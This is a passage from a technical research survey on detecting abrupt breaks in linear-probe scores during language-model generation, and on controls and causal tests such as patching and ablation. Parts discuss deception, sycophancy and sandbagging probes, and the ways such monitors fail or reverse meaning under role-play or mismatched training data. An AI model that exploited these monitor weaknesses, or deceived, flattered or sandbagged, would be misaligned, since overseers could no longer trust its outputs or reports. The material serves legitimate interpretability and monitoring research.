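We can estimate how long a ramp must be before it can be told apart from a step. If the score rises linearly by R noise standard deviations over w tokens, fitting a step instead of a ramp increases the expected squared error, divided by the noise variance, by about wR²/12. For a shift of two standard deviations over 20 tokens, the increase is 6.7. In a response of 1,000 tokens, the BIC penalty for the ramp's extra parameter is 6.9, so BIC would select the step about half the time. When it selects a step with scores this noisy, the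 analyst can conclude only that the change probably took no more than a few dozen tokens. If R is 5, the increase over the same 20 tokens is 42, and the ramp is easy to recognise.

Simulation gives a more reliable error rate than BIC. The analyst fits each model to the real series, generates new series from each fit, and counts how often the comparison selects the model that generated the data. If the comparison selects a step for 40% of simulated ramps, finding steps in a majority of the real traces is weak evidence that the changes are abrupt. Combining estimates of w across many responses also increases precision and doesn't require aligning the series.

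*When Does a Language Model Commit?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) computes a suitable series for yes-or-no questions, such as whether the sum of four numbers is even. The series is the exact log-odds that Qwen3-4B-Instruct assigned to the two answers at every token before the verdict. A linear readout of the hidden states recovered these log-odds with correlations of 0.93 to 0.96 within one prompt format, so the same test should be feasible with probe scores.

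They defined commitment as the first token at which the log-odds favoured the eventual answer by at least 2, a probability of 88%, with no later switch to the other answer. On average, this came 17 to 31 tokens before the answer appeared in the text. Varying the threshold gives some evidence of whether the change is abrupt, which a single crossing cannot show. The ramp from −5 to 5 crosses thresholds of 1, 2 and 4 at tokens 12, 14 and 18, whereas a jump over the same range crosses all three at once.

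Zhang and colleagues found that higher thresholds delayed commitment in all four versions of the task. Either the log-odds climbed over several tokens, or they jumped to a level below the higher thresholds and rose above them later. Fitting step and ramp models to each series would help tell these explanations apart.

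## Could the text or the probe have produced the break?

In the formula for a linear probe's score, s_t = w·h_t + b, the weights w and the constant b stay fixed while the model generates. A lasting shift in the score therefore always means that the hidden states moved along w. Since a probe cannot change halfway through a response, anyone who blames a break on an unstable probe must mean one of three things:

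- w is poorly determined, and another training run would have given different weights and perhaps no break
- w also responds to something irrelevant, such as position, formatting or the size of the hidden state
- w has lost its meaning, because the text is unlike the probe's training data

### Splitting the shift in two

Let d be the average hidden state after the break minus the average before it. The constant b cancels, so the shift in the average score is w·d. Now suppose we could split w into a valid part w_v, which responds to the property, and an erroneous part w_e, which responds to anything else. Then

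w·d = w_v·d + w_e·d

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers. The first rises when the answer is wrong, and the second rises when the text looks like algebra. If the probe's weights are w = (2, 1), the valid part of w is (2, 0) and the erroneous part is (0, 1).

| What happens | d | w_v·d | w_e·d | Shift in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer goes wrong | (1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| The text turns to algebra | (0, 2) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
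| Both, half as far | (0.5, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| The answer goes wrong as the algebra ends | (1, −2) | 2 | −2 | 0 |

The first three rows all give the shift from −1 to +1 in the invented series, and a change-point method's only input is the last column. In the fourth row, a real change produces no break.

If the training data contained little algebra, the second weight would be largely an accident. Another run might give w = (2, −0.1), and the turn to algebra would lower the score by 0.2 instead of raising it by 2, so retraining would reveal that the break was false. But if algebra accompanied wrong answers in the training data, every run would give the second number a weight near 1, and all the retrained probes would show the same false break.

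Even w = (2, 0) fails if the first number stops meaning "wrong". In a role-play, for example, it might rise whenever the character speaks.

A change in the size of the hidden state can also produce a break. If w·h = 4 and b = −5, the score is −1. Multiplying every number in h by 1.5 raises the score to +1, although h still points in the same direction.

Nobody can find w_e in a real probe by inspecting the weights. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) point out in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* that a classifier can give weight to some dimensions only to cancel noise. Suppose the first number is the property plus some noise, and the second is the same noise alone. The best weights are then (1, −1), because the −1 cancels the noise in the first number, even though the second number carries no information about the property. The −1 makes the score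 worse only on text where the noise in the two numbers no longer varies together.

### Would another training run agree?

A probe can be accurate even when w is poorly determined. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge (2026)* fits probes with 2,049 parameters to 64 examples, and warns that many different directions may separate so few points equally well. To check, it resamples the 32 training pairs 200 times, refits the probe each time and measures the cosine between the new direction and the original. The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, and the paper counts an average above 0.8 as stable. The test is lenient because every resample comes from the same 32 pairs.

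More training data makes a probe's direction more stable, but the direction still varies. Mehrafarin and Konstas used about 1.8 million hidden states per layer from LLaMA 3.1 8B and 2.2 million from Qwen 2.5 7B, across 25 tasks. They trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time. The median cosine between the two least similar versions was 0.82 for LLaMA and 0.84 for Qwen, even though any two versions shared three-quarters of their training questions. The difference between the two groups' means was far more stable, with a cosine of 0.99.

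With a cosine of 0.82 between the two probes' weights, most movements of the hidden state that shift one probe's score will shift the other's too. But a movement that leaves the difference-of-means score unchanged, because it is perpendicular to that probe's weights, can still register at up to 57% of its size on the logistic regression probe. A break in the logistic regression score is therefore more convincing if the difference-of-means probe also shows it.

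Changing the random seed is a weak test. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights has a single best solution, so the seed matters only if it changes the training data or if the fit stops early. Retraining with the same seed and data can be entirely uninformative. When *Same Probe, Different Numbers (2026)* repeated its training at a fixed seed, every accuracy was identical. The differences it reports between runs of one probe come from the numerical precision and batch size used to compute the hidden states, so anyone comparing score series should hold both constant.

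*Encoded but Not Decoded (2026)* trained syntax probes with three seeds and found that the seed's effect depended heavily on the model. Accuracy was 1.000, 0.979 and 0.979 for Qwen3-14B Instruct, but 0.604, 0.479 and 0.625 for Gemma-4 E4B Base. All the accuracies are multiples of 1/48, so the largest gap between seeds may amount to only seven test examples. Llama-3.2-1B Instruct scored 0.625 with every seed, but probes with equal accuracy can have different weights and make different mistakes.

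Disagreement also grows when the test data differ from the training data. In *The Confidence Manifold (2026)*, where the seeds controlled the data splits, the standard deviation of the AUROC was below 0.02 for ten of eleven models. It rose to about 0.20 when probes for Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B were applied to another dataset. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness (2026)* tested one probe, SAPLMA, on a task it was not trained on. The standard deviation across seeds was 0.10 on a single dataset and 0.05 after averaging over three, but that averaging doesn't help someone reading one response.

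These figures describe performance on whole test sets, so a researcher still has to measure directly how often scores from retrained probes would break at the same token.

### Can the probe read position instead?

Mehrafarin and Konstas's probe is a good test case here because its labels vary with token position. They copied each hidden state from a step-by-step response into a run where the model had to answer immediately, then labelled the state by whether that answer was correct. States from earlier tokens led to correct answers more often than states from later ones, so a probe could score well by detecting only a token's position in the response.

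They trained two kinds of control probe. For the first, they gave every hidden state at a given position the same random label, so the probe could predict the label only from position. For the second, they shuffled the real labels among hidden states at the same position, so the probe could learn only each position's success rate. The table gives average AUROCs.

| Model | Real labels | Random label per position | Labels shuffled within position |
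|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

The middle column confirms that a linear probe can extract position from the hidden state. The last column shows that position would have helped the real probe little on this task. The one clear failure was Qwen's probe on causal judgement questions. Its AUROC was 0.524, slightly below the position control's, so a break in its scores there would be meaningless.

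If a probe's score depends slightly on token position, it will drift slowly across the text, and a change-point method that fits steps may report that drift as a break. This dependence can therefore matter more for change-point detection than for the probe's accuracy.

Choosing training examples carefully can reduce w_e. Bajwa and Poesio did this for sycophancy, which they defined as agreeing with a user's false claim. In 29% of their negative examples, the assistant agreed with a true claim. A probe that had learned only to recognise agreement would misclassify those examples.

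### The word the model is about to write

A probe for the final answer may instead detect which candidate the model is about to name. Just before the model writes a candidate's name, its hidden state must contain the information needed to produce that name, whether or not the model will settle on that candidate as its answer.

In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) fitted two probes at the same positions, one to predict the next candidate the model would mention and the other to predict its final answer. Their main task, DecisionDepth, consists of synthetic puzzles in which every candidate appears once in the same role, so no surface feature reveals the answer. They kept only responses that ended correctly and used the token just before the first mention of a wrong candidate, if the right one had not yet appeared. The two targets always differ at these tokens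 because the next candidate mentioned is wrong and the final answer is right.

Each probe gave candidate k the score

s_k = (Ux)·(Va_k)

where x is the hidden state after centring and normalising, a_k is the model's own vector for the candidate, and U and V are learned matrices that reduce each vector to four numbers. For any one candidate this is still a linear score, w_k·x, with w_k = UᵀVa_k.

| Model and task | Responses | Next mention (chance) | Final answer (chance) |
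|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, DecisionDepth | 353 | .966 (.234) | .221 (.186) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DecisionDepth | 308 | .867 (.244) | .240 (.192) |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Logical Deduction | 379 | .705 (.211) | .166 (.173) |

For Qwen3.5-4B on DecisionDepth, the gap between the two probes after subtracting chance was .696, with a 95% interval of .648 to .744 that does not account for variation between training seeds. The Logical Deduction result is weaker evidence. Only 61 responses met the original conditions, so Han and colleagues used their planned fallback, a broader set that includes positions after the right answer had appeared.

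The DecisionDepth test on Qwen3.5-4B was repeated at earlier layers. At layer 16, neither the next mention nor the final answer was readable. From layer 20 on, the probe for the next mention was at least 90% accurate, while the probe for the final answer stayed near chance. The result is therefore not limited to the last layer, where the hidden state has to determine the next token.

A probe can also fail because it is too weak. To check this, they added the right candidate's vector to the hidden states at different strengths and refitted the final-answer probe. Accuracy was .975 at full strength, .317 at a tenth and .249 at a thirtieth, compared with .221 when they added nothing. The probe could therefore detect a fairly faint signal of this form, but it might still miss one that the model encodes in another way.

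#### What a score series would look like

Han and colleagues also tracked the final-answer probe around the point where the conclusion first names the answer.

| Position | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 16 tokens before the answer | .182 |
| 4 tokens before | .393 |
| 1 token before | .857 |
| 2 tokens after | .389 |

Running this probe at every token would probably show a sharp rise just before the answer. This rise may not mark the moment of decision, because it comes right before the answer and fades quickly. A settled decision should stay readable after the model has written the word, but here the probe's accuracy more than halves within three tokens. These accuracies are averages over many responses, so they don't show the shape of any single series, but they suggest a spike rather than a lasting step.

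#### The counterexample

The order reversed when Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU, this time with the model in thinking mode and a probe that combined all the tokens so far with learned weights. They tested every position in the reasoning where the model mentioned, within the next 64 tokens, an option other than its final answer. Over 467 questions, the final-answer probe at layer 22 beat its baseline by .628, while the next-mention probe beat its own by only .230.

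The final-answer probe beat its baseline by .402 even before the reasoning had referred to any option, so it was not just copying recent text. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's own answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5% of the time. In this setting, then, the hidden states carried information about the coming answer before the text did, but these results don't show when the model committed to that answer. The leads of the final-answer and next-mention probes over their baselines are also hard to compare, because the final answer is constant within a response while the next mention keeps changing.

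Nobody knows why the order reversed, because the model, task, positions and probe all changed together. Han and colleagues tried to separate these by testing two models on both tasks with the MMLU method. On DecisionDepth, the next-mention probes failed to train. In a check on Qwen3.5-4B, only 2 of 12 probes reduced their training loss. For Qwen3-8B, at each layer, one of the three seeds ended with a higher loss than it started with. Under rules fixed beforehand, they computed no accuracies for either model.

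They did obtain results for Qwen3.5-4B on MMLU, where the final answer again came out ahead, by .356 at layer 19. This hints that something other than the model reversed the order. However, they wrote the protocol for that run after one of its training checks failed, and they call the result exploratory.

Han and colleagues did not count an earlier test on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as support, although its scores resembled the DecisionDepth result, with .794 for the next option and .303 for the final one. A probe trained on shuffled next-option labels still scored .426, above the one-third expected by chance, because models tend to discuss options in order.

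#### How far it generalises

The study covers four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, three of them Qwen models. Its main result concerns correct responses that mention a wrong candidate first, mostly on one synthetic task. The verdicts also depend somewhat on the seed. On a broader set of DecisionDepth positions, the original single-seed analysis found only the next mention readable, but both targets were readable by the median of three seeds. Interventions on the model to establish causes were inconclusive.

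None of this contradicts the finding by Boppana and colleagues that answers to easy questions are readable early. Han and colleagues note that in such settings the model rarely writes the answer letter before its conclusion, so early probe scores are unlikely to reflect a letter the model is about to write. They also warn that a probe's failure to train is not evidence that the information is absent. The same caution applies to a flat score series from a weak probe.

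### What the training data contribute

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 deception probes on Gemma 2 9B. Like Bajwa and Poesio, they paired the same facts with an honest or a deceptive instruction. They varied the pair of instructions, the set of facts, the tokens and the layer, then measured how much each choice affected the probe's AUROC.

| Choice | Share of variance, Gemma 2 9B | Share of variance, Llama 3.3 70B |
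|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the system prompt | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Choice of tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

These are shares of the variance in performance between probes, not of the variance in scores within a response. They also depend on how widely the researchers varied each choice, and the researchers wrote 57 pairs of instructions but tried only three layers on Gemma. Even so, two people who both say they use "a deception probe" may be measuring quite different things.

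Natarajan and colleagues take the result as evidence that these probes detect an intent to deceive, but the scores may also reflect the wording of the instruction. Either way, the meaning of a score can reverse when the training instructions don't match the text being scored. On one set of lies told under pressure, the standard probe had an AUROC of 0.374, so honest responses usually scored as more deceptive than dishonest ones, and a rise in the score would more often have pointed to honesty. Training on instructions about lying under pressure raised the AUROC to 0.697, and probes trained directly on the test datasets reached at least 0.993 on nine out of ten of them.

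In one example, Gemma played a Boeing spokesperson and truthfully answered a question about the 737 MAX. The standard probe flagged the response as deceptive, while a probe trained on instructions about overt lies did not.

#### Text the model did not write

Researchers often train probes on text that they or another model wrote, then run them on the monitored model's own output. According to Papernotes' summary of *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation*, this does little harm to probes for properties that are visible in the text, but much more to probes for deception, sycophancy and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test).

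Chrabąszcz and colleagues, however, report that in their experiments on safety and mathematics, training probes on template text worked nearly as well as training them on the model's own responses. The effect of the training text seems to vary with the property and the probe, so training on the model's own output is the safer choice where possible.

The mismatch can also begin partway through a response. When Mehrafarin and Konstas ran each LLaMA probe on the other 24 tasks, the average AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.66. For transfer between arithmetic and other kinds of reasoning, it was only 0.55 to 0.63. If a response moves from calculation to explanation, a probe trained on arithmetic may lose most of its signal, and its average score may shift. Length is another risk. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini (2026)* reports that probes perform poorly on long contexts and multi-turn conversations.

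#### When the meaning reverses

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to tell factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions. To keep the probe from simply learning which answer the model was supposed to give, they included training data from conversations in which the user had declared an "opposite day" and asked for false answers.

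They then replayed a scripted conversation in which the assistant endorsed the spiritual power of chakras and finally described itself as a god. At several points they inserted a question with each possible answer and scored the answer token. Scores for general science questions stayed roughly the same, but for questions about chakras, false answers came to score as more factual than true ones. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the scores flipped back and forth as the speaker changed.

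The model's hidden states and behaviour both changed in these conversations, and its accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 77.8% to 0%. The probe may have been tracking which answer suited the model's role. If so, the label "factual" was accurate only outside the role-play. Lampinen and colleagues did not compute a running score, but it would probably have shown a break when the role changed. The effect was much weaker after stories clearly presented as fiction, and a 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma showed little change.

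### Controls for the probe

The shift in a linear score is w·d, so testing any other linear probe on the same break takes only one dot product with d. Dividing each shift by that probe's own long-run standard deviation makes the results comparable.

The easiest control is to refit the probe, say 100 times, on resampled training examples. If the shift varies widely or often changes sign across refits, the probe's weights w are too poorly determined for the shift to be evidence of a break. A stable shift rules out weights that depend on which examples happened to be sampled, but not a bias that all the training samples share.

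Comparing w with random directions tests whether the hidden state moved further along w than a general disturbance would move it. In a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, the cosine between d and a random direction is typically about 0.016. If the cosine between d and w is no larger than that, the probe's direction has no special connection with the break. A larger cosine proves little, because hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others, and fitted weights can line up with those directions whatever the labels mean.

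Control-task probes make a fairer comparison because they are fitted in the same way as the real probe. The analyst trains them on labels that depend only on position, or on another suspected feature such as the presence of digits. If their scores shift at the break by as much as the real probe's, that feature is enough to explain the shift. If only the real probe's scores shift, the analyst can rule out only the features that the control labels covered.

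Probes for unrelated properties, such as formality or topic, test for a broad change in the text. If most of them shift at the same token, the model has probably started writing a different kind of passage. Suppose the target probe is compared with 19 unrelated ones. If each of the 20 is equally likely to shift most, the target probe has a 1 in 20 chance of doing so by luck. The probes must differ in what they measure. Natarajan and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.85 among the scores from six of their deception probes, including those for evasion, forgery and white lies, so agreement among those six would be little independent confirmation.

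To check whether a change in the hidden state's length produced the break, the analyst can plot ‖h_t‖ separately and recompute the scores from h_t/‖h_t‖. A break that remains in the rescaled scores must come from a change of direction. If the break disappears, as it would in the example where every number grew by half, it came from a change in length, which may matter little to the model. When Mehrafarin and Konstas replaced a hidden state with one pointing towards the right answer, accuracy hardly changed as they scaled its length from half to four times the original.

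### Controls for the text

The simplest control for wording is to measure the score at matched positions where the event of interest did not happen. Suppose the score for "this answer is wrong" rises by 2.0 on average when the model writes "wait" and then corrects an error. The analyst should also measure the change where the model writes "wait" but corrects nothing, at a similar position and in a similar kind of passage. If the score rises by 1.6 there, only 0.4 of the original rise is related to the correction. If it doesn't rise at all, the word alone cannot explain the break.

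For a probe of the final answer, matching on the word isn't enough, because the model may be about to name that answer. Han and colleagues recommend fitting a next-mention probe at the same positions. If that probe explains the shift, the break may only reflect the upcoming word. A shift in the final-answer probe is more convincing when the model is about to mention a different candidate, or none.

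A stronger test runs the same words through the model in another context. For example, the analyst can take a passage of reasoning that ends with "so the total is 144" and place it after a question for which 144 is correct, then after the same question with one number changed so that 144 is wrong. If the score rises both times, the passage itself produces the break. If it rises only when 144 is wrong, the score depends on how the passage relates to the question. The score could still reflect a mismatch between the numbers rather than a recognised error, so the test needs many pairs with different kinds of changes.

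Bajwa and Poesio used an evaluation set of 27 scenarios, each with an honest and a deceptive version. The question and answer are identical in both versions, and only the system prompt indicates whether the answer is a lie.

This control works only if the context changes. A transformer computes its hidden states from the tokens so far, so replaying a response after its original prompt gives the same scores, apart from small numerical differences, whatever caused the break. This also means a break can appear in text the model didn't write. Lampinen and colleagues found similar reversals whether Gemma wrote its own side of the conversation or they replayed one written by another model.

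## What would show that the model's computation changed at the detected token?

Someone who claims that a model's computation changed at a certain token could mean any of these, each harder to show than the one above it:

- a quantity represented in the hidden state took a new value
- the new value affects what the model goes on to write
- different components of the model now do the computing

A break in the probe scores supports at most the claim that the model represents a new value, and only after controls have ruled out the probe and the wording as causes. It can't show that the model switched to different components, because the same mechanism can produce a new value. Suppose a model tracks a bank balance through a story, and a probe reads whether the account is overdrawn. The score jumps when the story mentions a $500 withdrawal from an account holding $300. The model may have subtracted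 the $500 with the same attention heads that handled every earlier payment. Since the weights stay fixed during generation, a change of components can only mean that different heads or layers carry the effect at different tokens.

### Does the new value affect the output?

#### Forced answering and resampling

The easiest test is to force an answer shortly before and shortly after the detected token. If the answer changes from B to C, the text up to the second point is enough to make the model answer C. But the second prompt contains more text, so the test can't show that the shift in the probe score contributed to the new answer.

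Forced answers also fluctuate. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced three Qwen3 models to answer after every sentence. On multiple-choice and numerical questions, the answer changed and then reverted within three sentences about three times per trace. A single change on either side of a break is therefore weak evidence, and Datta and colleagues count a new answer only once it has lasted for several sentences. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that the forcing phrase may also push the model to commit to an answer it would otherwise have kept reconsidering.

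Resampling the rest of the response from each point avoids the forcing phrase but takes a lot of compute. The researcher needs about 400 continuations from each point for an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 60% in the share of answers that are C. Resampling also compares two different texts, so it has the same difficulty separating the effect of the hidden state from the effect of the words.

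It can, however, reveal when a change began with a random draw. In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) sampled 20 answers to each of 61 prompts from the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B. For 27 prompts, the model gave at least two correct and at least two hallucinated answers. The computation was identical across runs of the same prompt until the software drew the first token, and the runs usually diverged at the next step. A break just after such a token may be the model's response to the draw rather than the result of anything it had worked out. A researcher can check this by trying alternative tokens at that position, as Bigelow and colleagues did.

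#### Corrupting the text

Scalena and colleagues tested how much the answer depends on the numbers before and after the commitment boundary, the sentence with the largest rise in confidence. They changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on AIME 2025 problems by up to 5 in either direction, then forced the model to answer. The table shows how often it still gave its original answer.

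| Share of numbers altered | Altered before the boundary | Altered after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The gap is large, but the conditions differed in more than the location of the altered numbers. When the researchers altered the earlier numbers, they also cut off all the text after the boundary, so nothing later in the trace could restate the answer. They kept the whole trace when they altered the later numbers, and its intact early part was already enough to produce the answer.

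The early part also includes the boundary sentence, which may state the answer. If it does, altering the stated answer could change the forced answer simply because the model copies it. A fairer comparison would alter the other early numbers but keep the later text and any statement of the answer unchanged.

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) kept the full trace but replaced one step at a time with text of the same length from another problem, in 1,733 responses. Replacing a step after the answer's probability had stabilised lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for a neighbouring step and 2.1 for a random one. Steps after the probability stabilises do seem to matter less, although no single step mattered much.

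Both experiments identify which words the answer depends on. To test whether the answer depends on a value in the hidden state, the researcher has to hold the words fixed and change that value.

#### Activation patching

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model, the source, into another, the target, without changing the target's text. For a linear probe, we can change only the part of the hidden state that the probe reads:

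h′ = h + (s* − s) w/‖w‖²

Here s is the current score and s* is the target score, such as the average before the break. If setting the score to s* makes the old answer more likely again, something along w affects the output.

Faults in the probe also affect this test. The earlier probe has weights (2, 1), and its first input rises when the answer is wrong, while its second rises when the text looks like algebra. Lowering the probe's score by 2 subtracts 0.8 from the first input and 0.4 from the second, so either change could have caused the effect.

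Copying the whole hidden state is less specific, but it is a useful positive control. *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) uses it to check that later generation can respond to a change at the chosen layer. If a full replacement has no effect, a null result for the probe's direction is uninformative. The same experiment replaces a random subspace as a negative control.

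Negative controls matter because destroying an activation can have nearly the same effect as replacing it with a meaningful one. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) studied a 160-million-parameter model at a stage of training when it gave a repeated name a higher logit than the correct one. Patching in a matched activation raised the correct name's logit relative to the repeated name's by 0.953, and a random replacement raised it by 0.920, so almost none of the effect depended on what the new activation contained.

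Akarlar patched activations between correct and hallucinated runs of the same prompt. Putting an activation from a hallucinated run into a correct one produced a hallucination in up to 87.5% of trials, depending on the layer. The reverse patch corrected a hallucination in at most 33.3% of trials. Akarlar takes this asymmetry as evidence that hallucination is a stable state that is easy to enter and hard to leave.

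The controls cover only the corrections. Patching in activations from a different prompt corrected 12.5% of hallucinations, and simply resampling the prompts gave a correct answer 10.4% of the time. Since correct answers to these prompts were rare anyway, almost any disruption might turn a correct run into a hallucination, so the 87.5% rate for that change needs its own random-patch control. The samples were small, with 24 trials per condition. Patching layer 20 at the first step corrected 29.2% of hallucinations in one set of trials and 12.5% in another.

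#### Removing the probe's direction

Direction removal, or ablation, subtracts the part of the hidden state that lies along the probe's weights:

h′ = h − α(h·ŵ)ŵ

where ŵ is w scaled to length 1. A strength of α = 1 removes that component exactly, and a higher strength reverses it. At α = 10, for example, a component of 4 becomes −36.

Li and colleagues used this method to check whether an early internal sign of the answer influences what the model finally writes. They removed the vector that the model uses to compute the answer token's logit, rather than a direction from a trained probe. Removing this vector in a late layer may therefore simply stop the model from writing that word.

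They tested two 7B and two 32B models on three benchmarks, at four layers each, and recorded how often an answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The highest rate was 55% (11 of 20 questions), for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on the planning task ProsQA. The 95% interval for that rate is about 34% to 74%, before correcting for having picked the highest of 48 results. The rate was 10% or less in 32 of the 48.

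For each setting, Li and colleagues also tried strengths of 1, 3, 5 and 10 and reported the one that changed the answer's probability most. At the higher strengths, some responses degenerated into repeated fragments of the answer word. Since this model normally gets 98.3% of ProsQA questions right, nearly every change must have been from right to wrong, which any sufficiently damaging intervention would cause. Removing random directions at the same strengths would show how much of the 55% was due to general damage, but they describe no such control.

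Two other studies from 2026 did include one. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) removed a direction associated with derailed responses at all 80 layers, because later layers could otherwise write it back. Derailed responses fell from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one half of the data and from 23 to 5 in the other. Removing a random direction instead left the counts almost unchanged, at 19 and 23. This is much stronger evidence that the direction itself matters.

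*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) removed the direction of a false answer from Minerva-7B, which corrected 11 of 25 responses. Removing a random direction corrected none but changed the wording of 7, so counting changed outputs would have exaggerated the effect.

One random direction may not be enough as a control. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), adding a random direction to the hidden states lowered the rate of the target category in generated stories by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at another. The paper states that a single direction can't characterise random directions in general. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) uses a stricter control by also removing a direction that failed validation. That direction comes from the same fitting procedure as the real one, so it should share more of the procedure's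 side effects than a random direction would.

### Why interventions mislead in both directions

An intervention can miss a real effect when the model holds the same information in more than one place. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a simple example in which the hidden state contains a value twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads only the first copy. Removing that copy has no effect if the model uses the second, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the model doesn't need y. If the model uses the first copy, its performance collapses. In both cases the second copy is still available, so the researcher hasn't tested what happens without y.

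Jiang tested small sequence models on tasks such as tracking whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. After removing a probe's direction, Jiang trained a new probe on the altered states, and it recovered the original accuracy. Removing one direction lowered a pretrained Mamba model's accuracy on the odd-or-even task by only 0.02%. Repeating the removal until no linear probe could read the value lowered the relative accuracy of two pretrained models by 71% and 89%, while removing random subspaces of the same size lowered it by less than 3%.

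If a researcher resets the score only at the detected token, neighbouring tokens may also hold copies of the new value, which attention can carry forward. Refitting the probe after the intervention and checking whether the break reappears would detect at least the copies that a linear probe can read.

False positives arise when an intervention pushes activations outside their normal range. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), strong interventions made small models write in the target language but often made them repeat themselves in loops, especially when applied at the last layers. These outputs would have counted as successes if only their language had been measured.

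Activations that are normal in one run can be abnormal when patched into another. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) patched the outputs of single feed-forward layers into a run with a different context and found effects of −5% to −20% across most of the middle layers. It attributes these negative effects to the mismatch between the patch and its new context rather than to layers that suppress the behaviour. Researchers should therefore check that the altered score and the norm of the hidden state stay within the range seen in ordinary responses, and measure fluency separately from the answer.

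### Do different components carry the effect?

To test whether the model uses different components after the break, the researcher needs one output measure that works on both sides of it, such as the log-odds of answer C over answer B when the model has to answer. The researcher neutralises each attention head in a window before the break and records how much the log-odds change, then repeats this in a window after it. This gives two profiles, each with one number per head.

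The profiles should look alike if the same mechanism produced a new value, even though the answers differ. If different components took over, some heads should matter only before the break and others only after it. It's better to compare the patterns of the effects than their sizes, because every effect may grow as the model becomes more confident.

No published study appears to have made this comparison around a break in probe scores. In the closest study, *Characterize Then Distill*, Saha Roy (2026) examined how Qwen3-14B assigns diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries. The first letter of a code indicates the clinical area. Saha Roy forced the model to name a code early to find the earliest point from which it reliably gave the right letter. For 36% of the 2,064 letters, that point was in the reasoning since the previous code, a median of seven tokens before the letter.

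The heads that mattered in the 64 tokens up to that point were mostly different from those that mattered when the model wrote the letter. The two sets shared none of their top 8 heads and 9 of their top 40. Two random sets of 40 from the model's 1,600 heads would share about one. Noise in the rankings alone doesn't explain the small overlap between the two positions, because 31 of the top 40 heads were the same when Saha Roy repeated the letter-writing analysis on new responses with a shorter list of codes in the prompt.

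Saha Roy then removed the top 16 heads of each set at each position and made the model answer early. The table shows what share of its preference for the correct letter the model lost. A share above 1 means that the preference reversed.

| Where the heads were removed | Heads that matter early | Heads that write the letter |
|---|---|---|
| The 64 tokens of reasoning | 1.32 | 0.16 |
| The phrase that forces the answer | 0.48 | 1.01 |

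This is good evidence that different heads matter at different positions, but it doesn't show that the model switched mechanisms during a response. The early heads direct 25% of their attention to the discharge summary, compared with 8% for random heads, and the other set of heads acts when the model writes the code. The model could divide the work this way for every code it assigns. Saha Roy also located the early point by forced answering, not with a probe.

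Forced answers need to be interpreted cautiously. In the same study, removing the early heads while leaving the original text in place reduced both the forced preference and the preference at the written letter, but the second reduction was only 23% as large as the first. Saha Roy concludes that a model can give an answer when forced before it has decided on that answer.

The study also shows how easily a head can look important. In ordinary prose, where the model was not choosing a code, the same procedure identified 309 heads as helping and 282 as hindering a randomly chosen letter, despite a 5% limit on the false discovery rate. Saha Roy subtracted these background effects before ranking the heads. A comparison across a break needs a similar baseline, because the model may use different heads for digits than for words.

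Testing attention heads one at a time can miss an effect that many of them share. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) copied head outputs from Qwen2.5-0.5B runs with step-by-step reasoning into runs without it. Patching single heads did not shift the output meaningfully, so they patched selected heads together. This moved the output towards that of the step-by-step run, whereas patching in random activations did not.

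Choosing how to neutralise a head is also a problem. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) notes that setting a head's output to zero gives later layers inputs unlike those they normally receive. Replacing the output with its average is less disruptive, but *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) found it hard to define a suitable average for reasoning text, which varies in length, topic and stage. With the averages it tried, performance fell from about 60 to about 50 whether the removed heads were linked to reasoning or came from the base model, so the test could barely distinguish the two groups.

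There is little reason to expect, by default, that the model switches components at the detected token. *How to think step-by-step* (2024) found that the heads important for one reasoning subtask were good predictors of those important for the others. But a switch could also happen while the probe score stays steady. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), none of the models had the same three leading heads for grammatical agreement at training steps 2,000 and 143,000, and the leading heads often changed after the behaviour had stabilised. This shows that similar behaviour can come from different components, though it isn't direct evidence about generation because training changes the weights.

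### A confirmatory design

A study could test all three claims on the same responses:

1. Choose the probe, layer, detector and threshold using one set of questions, then fix them.
2. Run the detector on new questions and compute a location interval for each break, such as tokens 371 to 430. Place the "before" window ahead of token 371 and the "after" window past token 430.
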